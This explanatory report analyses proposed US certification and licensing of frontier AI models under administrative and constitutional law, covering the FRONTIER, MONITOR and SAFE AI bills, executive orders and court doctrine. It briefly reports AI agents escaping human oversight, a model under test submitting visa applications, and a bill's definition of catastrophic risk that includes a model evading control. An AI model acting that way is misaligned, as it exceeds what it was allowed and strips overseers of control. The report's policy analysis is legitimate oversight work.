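# Public certification of frontier AI safety: agency design and administrative law

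## Certificates, licences and audits: the terms and the bills before Congress

Public certification of frontier AI safety would mean that a government body, or a private body under government supervision, tests the most capable AI models and decides whether they are safe enough to release. Several laws and bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. American agencies already make such decisions about other products. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests them under voluntary agreements with the companies that train them ("developers"). In the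 second half of 2026, several members of Congress wrote bills that would give the testing legal force.

Politicians and journalists use "audit", "certification" and "licence" almost interchangeably in this debate. But the three have different legal consequences, and most of the arguments about whether a scheme is lawful depend on which one it really is.

### One dangerous model under five legal instruments

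Suppose a company has just finished training a model and plans to release it in two weeks. Testers ask it to help produce a dangerous pathogen, and it gives competent laboratory guidance that no public source offers, so it fails by the testers' threshold.

If the test was only an evaluation, nothing follows in law. An evaluation is a measurement of what a model can do or how it behaves. It binds nobody, and the company may release the model on schedule. (The result could still matter later, since a plaintiff suing over a death would very much like to show a jury that the company knew.)

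An audit is an outside examiner's opinion on whether a developer meets a stated standard, so the result depends on the standard. One of the bills before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make large developers hire an auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with their own published safety frameworks. If a company's framework forbids releasing a model with a particular capability and the company releases one anyway, the auditor would report a deviation, and the Attorney General could sue because the bill would oblige developers to follow their frameworks. If the framework instead permits the release, and federal minimum requirements allow that, the developer would pass its audit even though the model had failed a test for that capability. The auditor could not stop the release in either case.

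Certification is a formal finding by an authorized body that a model or developer meets a standard. If a model is denied a certificate, what the company loses depends on a separate rule that makes some benefit conditional on certification. A refrigerator that misses the federal Energy Star standard cannot carry the label, but shops can still sell it. Similarly, the government might refuse to buy uncertified models, or insurers might refuse to cover them, while releasing them remains legal.

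A licence is a permission without which an activity is unlawful. A licensing requirement binds every developer, including one that never applied. If a model fails the test, its developer gets no licence and breaks the law by releasing it. A document can work as a licence under another name. An airline cannot fly an aircraft without an airworthiness certificate, so that certificate works as a licence. The Administrative Procedure Act counts certificates, approvals and even registrations as licences when they operate as permissions.

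Under an emergency suspension power, a company needs no permission to release a model. To stop it, the government must act against that company by name and give reasons. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them break it, and would cover modified copies of the model by default. Each day of violation could cost $10 million. A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported.

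If the agency does nothing, a company can release its model under a suspension power but not under a licensing requirement.

### Agencies, rules and orders

An agency is a part of the government, other than Congress and the courts, that exercises legal authority. The Food and Drug Administration and the Commerce Department are both agencies. An agency can bind private companies only where a statute gives it the authority.

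Agencies use that authority in two ways. In rulemaking, an agency writes a general standard for the future, such as a rule that no developer may release a model that gives novices serious help with biological weapons unless specified safeguards are in place. In adjudication, it decides a particular party's case, such as whether a company's model meets that rule. Granting or refusing a licence is adjudication. A certifier would normally need both powers, because a standard has to exist before a model can be judged against it.

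The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure for federal agencies. For most binding rules, an agency must publish a proposal, accept written comments from the public, and explain its final decision. The APA's requirements for adjudications vary widely, and other statutes often add more. An affected company can usually sue once the agency has taken final action, and a court will set the decision aside if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which roughly means that the agency ignored relevant facts or gave no adequate reason.

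The FRONTIER Act requires every regulation issued under it to go through notice and comment, and courts reviewing a final emergency order to apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

### The bills

The oldest of the current proposals grew out of a much longer document, the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). That week President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review. The sponsors argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Congress now had to supply a national framework.

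The draft drew criticism for its preemption of state law, meaning that federal law would displace it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the clause and a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework so far, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would displace so much state law.

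Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, was referred that day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. The bill would still preempt state law, but only on risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting.

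Its duties rise with the size of the developer. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on it at or before release and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, must also publish a safety framework, undergo the annual audit and register. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence. An IVO has a harder job than the annual auditor because it must assess whether the company's precautions are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

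The bill licenses assessors. It also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current registration, which is close to a licence. But the registration form covers owners, addresses and contacts, so a company with a dangerous model can register if its paperwork is in order.

Under this scheme, if the imagined model came from a very large developer, the IVO would send its adverse report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on them. If the IVO thought the danger amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The text itself does not block the model's release in the meantime. Release would be unlawful only if it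 breached the company's own framework, a corrective-action rule written by the department, or an emergency order.

In November Trahan released a revised version of the bill. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a briefing from the AI newsletter *Transformer*, reported two main changes. The federal rules became a minimum that states may exceed, and the bill added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can train more capable successors on their own. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December, though Trahan has described their talks as continuing.

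Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only true licensing bill in the group. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a regime in which IVOs assess advanced models and a developer needs approval before releasing one. Under the bill, the company could not lawfully release the imagined model without that approval.

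The third proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, presented the outline as a floor for state law with civil penalties and emergency powers. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place federal evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before outside release. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release, so on that description the bill falls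 between a licence and a suspension power.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Under Secretary in the Commerce Department; emergency orders from the Secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with CAISI setting requirements |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for bigger developers | Frontier models | Advanced models | Frontier models |
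| Who tests | The developer, with licensed IVOs assessing the largest developers | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a failure triggers | Report and proposed corrections; possible emergency order | Possible government block; no binding federal safety standards | No approval, so no lawful release | Breach of a federal standard; Secretary can block release |
| Status, early December 2026 | In House committees | Released in November, without Obernolte | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |

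None of these is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and unfinished bills will expire then, so the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats will control. The proposals also build in long delays. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would wait 18 months, although the emergency power would start almost at once. The July FRONTIER text gives the department 180 days to write the IVO rules and requires the largest developers to hire an IVO within a year after the first one is licensed. If the department uses its full 180 days, that also comes to about 18 months, plus the time it takes to approve an IVO.

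### The argument over mandatory certification

The first argument for compulsion is that if the imagined model helps somebody start an epidemic, most of the victims will be people who never dealt with the company, and damages cannot bring back the dead. The company also knows more about the model than any outsider does and earns money by releasing it early. In Jacobs's words, "No industry gets to police itself".

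Voluntary commitments leave that incentive in place, because each company decides how far its own commitment goes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made this point in a September letter to Senate leaders whose signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories cited the summer's incidents of AI agents escaping human oversight and asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, took up the companies' own suggestion of independent on-site monitors and argued that only legislation would bind every company to it.

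These are good arguments for binding rules, but they justify a licence only if acting after release would be too late. That premise is clearly true when a developer publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make the model run), since nobody can recall copies from strangers' computers. It is weaker for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can cut off access the same day, although it cannot take back what the model has already explained to users.

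The usual objection is cost, and above all delay. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the federal government has worried that too much regulation would chill AI development. The FRONTIER sponsors' answer is the size tiers, which spare small companies the expensive duties but don't address a shortage of examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a release gate run through CAISI would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, so the office would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An understaffed licensing office can delay safe models or approve unsafe ones, and a company with a launch date will press for approval.

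Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The risk is clearest with private assessors, because under the July FRONTIER text each developer picks and hires its own IVO, and there are very few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five and suggests that at this scale government assessors could be faster and more independent. To address the risk, the FRONTIER bill requires conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report on the IVOs' independence from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Capture can also work through entry requirements, since an established company can afford a licensing process that a new rival cannot. CSIS notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. Licensing may still be a good idea, but this is a reason to examine which firms could easily meet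 the requirements.

The objection about immature tests is the hardest to answer. When a model fails a biological-weapons test, the result is fairly informative because the testers have seen it do the dangerous thing. A pass is much less informative because it may mean only that the testers did not find the right way to ask, and a government certificate would give that result more authority than it deserves. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is too hard to measure and moves too fast for anyone to write perfect, permanent rules. Freedman proposes a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes" and praises the FRONTIER Act as a step towards it.

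The July text provides only part of that accountability. The department must write rules for revoking an IVO's licence when models the IVO verified prove inadequately protected. But the bill shields a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless a victim or a victim's representative can prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. An IVO that honestly used a bad test and passed the imagined model could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing.

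## What the government can require without a new law

None of those bills has passed, so for now a federal test of a frontier model needs either the developer's consent or a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), a dispute about telephone regulation, the Supreme Court treated it as elementary that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. A Commerce Department letter forbidding a developer to release a model would therefore be binding only if a statute authorized it.

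The President cannot fill the gap by executive order alone. An executive order directs the executive branch. It can set priorities, create committees and steer the discretion that a statute already gives an agency, but it binds a private company only where a statute or the Constitution gives the President power over that company. The classic case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman ordered the government to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents that kind of seizure power in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which courts still use, sorts cases by what Congress has done. Presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when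 the President acts against Congress's will.

No federal statute makes it unlawful to release a frontier model without permission, so an executive order alone cannot require developers to get a licence.

### CAISI and testing by consent

The Commerce Department set up CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, days after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus to standards and national security. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency with no general power to regulate companies.

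CAISI needs no special power to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance and security. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. Under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, NIST receives major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't cover every frontier company or provide for telling the public about the tests.

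More companies agreed to share models in May 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported. But CAISI had to take down its announcement of new agreements shortly after posting it, while the White House was still working on its own order, according to a person quoted in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The order then gave CAISI no role by name, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer Axios' questions about the omission. The Secretary of Commerce does have a consulting role through the director of NIST, so CAISI may have some indirect influence. The White House can easily sideline an office that exists by administrative decision, since it can hand the office's work to another agency without asking Congress.

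### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section sets up the review of frontier models.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, consulting several other offices, must build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The process must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director decides which models are covered after consulting other officials, so the NSA has the main say over both the standard and its application. The order contains no numerical threshold such as 10^26 operations. The benchmarks don't cover biology, so a model that gives competent help with a pathogen would not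 be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

Developers may then ask the government whether a model they are building meets the threshold. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may help the government choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although press accounts often described them as 30 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework. An earlier draft had 90 days, and industry leaders had pushed for 14, according to The Record.

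Under section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That disclaimer limits only the order's section on frontier models, so it would not stop Congress from creating a licence, or a later order from relying on another statute. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that loses trade secrets during the review would have to rely on its agreement with the government or on some other law.

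Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies cannot opt out of NSA oversight, although most of the system is voluntary. This is true only in that a company can't prevent the NSA from measuring a model on the market or concluding that it crosses the threshold. The designation carries no duty or penalty, so it is an evaluation rather than a certification that anything depends on. Before release, the NSA can run its benchmarks only if the developer cooperates.

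The framework was due by August 1. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that, according to a White House official, the government finished it on time, and that companies expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. The administration briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others on August 4 but had no plans to publish the document (Fortune, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Smaller labs were unhappy about this, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). On September 9, a coalition of advocates asked the President to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

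The framework can lawfully stay secret as long as it only describes an offer, but the secrecy would be a serious problem if the framework began to work as a rule. Agencies normally have to put binding rules through notice and comment, although the APA exempts military and foreign affairs functions. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the classified criteria will get no public comment and that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet them. It also warns that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company. A jury deciding whether a developer had been careless could hear that it had refused a review that all its main competitors had accepted.

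### The SI Force and the 31 December deadline

On September 29, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a separate accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The SI Force adopted a charter at a meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026),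 in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed that by December 31 each company would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports these dates and adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract on December 31.

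Press accounts of the deadlines mention no statute. The government can record a company's promise without one, but it would need one to punish the company for breaking that promise. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and has no general power to regulate American businesses. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which is probably the most accurate description. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, found no clear penalties in the accord and no definition of the "critical areas" that the companies' controls are supposed to monitor.

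A public promise can still gain legal force indirectly. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long brought cases against companies that broke their public promises about privacy and data security. A developer that advertised an outside safety audit to customers without hiring an auditor would risk a similar case. But the commission would be enforcing the company's statement to customers, so it would find it much harder to bring a case against a company that quietly dropped the commitment before using it in marketing.

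### When a request becomes a command

The administration has tried to present its role as modest. In June the White House denied on social media that it was conducting oversight of AI models, saying that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (King & Spalding, 2026). By October its tone had changed. After a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, the SI Force told AI companies to report and fix rogue behaviour immediately, and warned that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

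The Supreme Court has two main cases on official requests of this kind. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or fine anyone, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that this was informal censorship and that the distributor's compliance was not voluntary.

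*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same idea to financial regulation. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had privately offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's for other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. A unanimous Court held that the NRA had stated a valid First Amendment claim. Officials may criticize and persuade, but they may not use threats of government power to suppress speech. To tell the difference, courts look at the official's wording, tone and regulatory authority, whether the message mentioned bad consequences, and whether the listener took it as a threat.

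By those standards, the SI Force's October warning is a close case. The wording is threatening, but the statement named no consequence, and the SI Force's chairman regulates none of the recipients. But one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, which buys AI models and has shown that it will use that position. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, and several lawsuits followed, as the Washington Examiner reported. A company that remembers this may read an unstated threat into the warning.

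A developer that wants to sue would also have difficulty relying on *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, because they protect speech, and a demand to hire an auditor or report an incident does not obviously suppress any. Pressure to withhold a research paper would fit the cases well. Pressure to withhold model weights might fit too, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether weights count as speech. The developer could also argue that the agency had gone beyond its statute, but a stern phone call is rarely the kind of final action that the APA lets courts review. Few developers want to sue a customer as large as the federal government.

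Procurement gives the government more room, because a buyer may set conditions. Agencies could decide to buy only models that CAISI has tested, and most frontier developers would probably comply. The procurement statutes and the First Amendment limit such conditions. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a law about economical and efficient purchasing. Most of the appeals courts that considered the mandate ruled against it, finding that it had too little to do with purchasing. A testing requirement for the models that an agency itself uses is much closer to ordinary purchasing, but one that covered everything a vendor sold would face the same objection. The Supreme Court has also held, in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), that the government may not end a contract in retaliation for the contractor's protected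 speech.

### Older statutes that might compel testing

The administration has gone beyond requests at least once. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but does not identify the legal basis. Three bodies of law are the most likely sources of authority for such an order.

Export control is the most powerful of the government's existing tools. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and it can impose the requirement on one company by letter. In January 2025 the department issued a general rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, using the 10^26 threshold, and withdrew it that May. Congress exempted the department's work under the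 Act from most of the APA, including its provisions on public comment and judicial review. Showing technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export, so a strict order could disrupt the work of a developer's own research staff. A developer facing such an order might well agree to a safety test to get a licence.

But export law doesn't cover a purely domestic release, and the department has generally not treated remote use of software as an export of the software. Its regulations also exclude published software, so they don't cover the release of open weights, where the case for acting in advance is strongest.

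The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to collecting information. Biden's 2023 order relied on it to make developers report large training runs and the results of their safety tests, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act also allows the government to inspect a company's "premises or property" when necessary to administer the Act. The government could argue that a model on a server is property and that running a test on it is an inspection. That argument is reasonable, at least for models with military uses. Claiming that the government may also forbid a release because of what the inspection finds would stretch the Act much further. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so they are a poor basis for a permanent certifier.

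The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President block or regulate transactions after declaring an emergency. The emergency must concern a threat that comes substantially from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An American company's release of its own model to Americans does not easily meet either condition. The Act also protects the exchange of information and informational materials across borders.

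### The major questions doctrine and the tariff ruling

A court may refuse to read an old statute as covering AI testing, even where its words could be read that way. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Court was suspicious because the agency had found a sweeping power in a little-used provision, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme.

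In February 2026 the Court held, six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not allow the President to impose tariffs. The government had argued that the President's power under the statute to "regulate" importation includes tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine and saw no exception to it for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented because they thought the statute did authorize tariffs.

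A federal licence for frontier models based on any of these older statutes would be especially vulnerable to this argument. The economic stakes are very large, no existing statute mentions approving AI models, and Congress is considering several bills that would create the power but has passed none. The government's best reply would be that the doctrine has less force in national security, a point no majority of the Court has settled. But the government could lose even without the doctrine. In the tariff case, six justices agreed that a general power to regulate did not include the power to impose tariffs.

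A demand for information is much easier to defend than a ban on release. Only a handful of companies would have to respond, the cost to each would be small, and the Defense Production Act expressly provides for reports and inspections. A court could uphold a duty to hand over test results and still strike down a ban that relied on the same statute.

### The exclusivity clause

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Congress would expressly grant the Secretary of Commerce an emergency suspension power, which would answer the major questions objection for orders within the terms of that grant. Section 8(l) would make those emergency orders the only federal means of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

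The clause helps a developer mainly by closing off other ways for the government to stop a model. An administration could otherwise try an export-control letter to avoid the Act's required finding and court review. Under the clause, a President who used another statute to stop a model for the same reason would be acting against Congress's expressed will, which is the weakest position in Justice Jackson's scheme.

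The drawback is that nobody else in the federal government could step in if the Secretary hesitated. Even if the NSA were convinced that a model was about to cause a disaster, it would still have to persuade the Commerce Department.

The clause's reach also depends heavily on the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk". An administration could restrict a model for a different stated reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and argue that the clause did not apply. Whether the clause would have blocked the suspension of Anthropic's model depends on the reason the government gave. The clause probably also doesn't cover a refusal to buy a model, since the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

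Congress has had trouble making a statute exclusive before. It meant the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and its companion provisions to be the exclusive means of conducting domestic electronic surveillance for intelligence. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration wiretapped without the warrants that the Act required, and later argued that Congress had implicitly permitted this by authorizing military force against al-Qaeda. In 2008 Congress responded by providing that only an express statutory authorization could create another exception. Section 8(l) would be open to the same kind of argument, based on any later statute on AI or national security that gave the President broad powers in general words.

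## How much discretion Congress may give a certifying agency

An express grant of power would answer the major questions objection, but a statute can also fail because it gives an agency too little guidance on how to use its power. Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not transfer that power to anyone else. Congress may let an agency work out how to apply a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court set out this test, which courts still use, in *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a case about import duties.

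A certifier needs a good deal of discretion, since nobody can list in advance every way a model could be dangerous. A developer that lost a decision could therefore argue that Congress had unconstitutionally delegated its legislative power to the agency, but this argument has rarely succeeded. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, counts only two cases in which the Supreme Court has struck down a statute on this ground, both in 1935.

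### From hot oil to phone bills

Both of the 1935 cases concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Act let the President ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", meaning oil pumped in excess of state limits. The Court struck down the provision eight to one because Congress had not told the President when to impose the ban. A few months later, in *Schechter Poultry*, the Court unanimously struck down the President's power to approve "codes of fair competition" that trade groups drafted for their own industries. Congress had never defined fair competition, so the President could approve almost any rule for almost any business.

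After that the Court found other ways to deal with vague statutes. In the Benzene case (1980), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit on workers' exposure to benzene from ten parts per million to one. Its statute allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. The Court rejected the new limit five to four. Four of the five read the statute narrowly, partly to avoid a delegation problem, and held that OSHA first had to find a "significant" risk. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well worry about a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapour. The fifth, Justice William Rehnquist, would have struck the provision down because it left OSHA to decide whether to accept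 some future deaths to save money.

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Clean Air Act provision that requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The appeals court had objected that the EPA could not explain why its ozone limit should be 0.08 parts per million rather than somewhat higher or lower. Justice Antonin Scalia read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and wrote that the Court had never demanded a determinate criterion for how much harm is too much. Under the same opinion, Congress must give an AI agency more guidance the more power it grants, and the agency cannot rescue a defective statute by adopting a limit of its own.

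The latest major case, the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), concerned the payments telephone carriers must make to a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate, which was 25.2 percent of projected revenue in early 2022. The challengers argued that this was a tax, so Congress had to set a numerical limit. The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed them.

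The statute required contributions "sufficient" to support the programmes, so the FCC may collect neither less nor more than they need. The upper limit had meaning only because Congress had also described the beneficiaries and limited the subsidies to services that are essential, widely used and affordable. Congress could call universal service an "evolving" level of service because those criteria stayed the same as the technology changed. According to a review on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, the three main opinions in the case all stressed proportionality and statutory context, and lower courts may develop both ideas further.

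### Is the FRONTIER standard definite enough?

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO assesses whether a very large developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving non-public help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Losses in share value don't count, nor does harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

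The argument for upholding this standard is that Congress would have settled the general policy that developers must reduce catastrophic risk until the benefits outweigh it. Developers need not go further, because the IVO recommends only the corrective actions "necessary" to reach the acceptable level. The standard's boundaries are also unusually specific, so a court could easily see, for example, that an assessor had wrongly counted an accident that injured 20 people. The standard sets no maximum probability, but that omission is not fatal after *Whitman*.

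The argument against starts with the bill's numbers, which describe the size of a disaster but not its likelihood. The bill also doesn't define "anticipated benefits", so it is unclear whose benefits count, over what period, and whether they include the developer's profits. Congress would answer part of Rehnquist's objection by deciding that benefits can outweigh deaths. But it would leave the assessor, and the Under Secretary who approves the assessor's methods, to decide how much scientific progress or economic growth justifies a given chance of mass death. The Court expects Congress to give the most guidance when a delegation affects the whole economy, and general-purpose models are used throughout it.

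Some critics of broad delegation have recommended this kind of balancing. Oxford University Press' *Briefs in Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* describes a brief for Orrin Hatch and Tom Bliley, two Republican members of Congress, which argued that a cost-benefit requirement would make the Clean Air Act constitutional. Gimre (2021), in *Gundy v. United States*, suggested that cost-benefit analysis could help the EPA defend its rules if the Court revived the nondelegation doctrine. But balancing only constrains an official who has to follow rules about which costs and benefits to count, and the July text has few rules about benefits.

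The Supreme Court would very probably uphold the standard anyway. It has accepted looser ones, and three of the six justices in the *Consumers' Research* majority were conservatives. A lower court might not uphold it. The full Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, called the limits in the telephone statute "contentless" before the Supreme Court reversed it.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Existing approval statutes give agencies at least as much room.

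| Product | What the agency must find | Do benefits count? | Where the detail comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Tests show the drug is safe, and substantial evidence shows it works | Yes | Statutory rules on clinical evidence, then FDA judgment on each drug |
| Aircraft designs | The design meets the FAA's safety standards | Not in the individual decision | FAA regulations and guidance |
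| Reactors | Adequate protection of public health and safety | Not in deciding what protection is adequate | Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules and judgment |
| Frontier models (July FRONTIER text) | Mitigation is adequate for benefits to outweigh catastrophic risk | Yes | Harm thresholds in the bill; assessors' methods for the rest |

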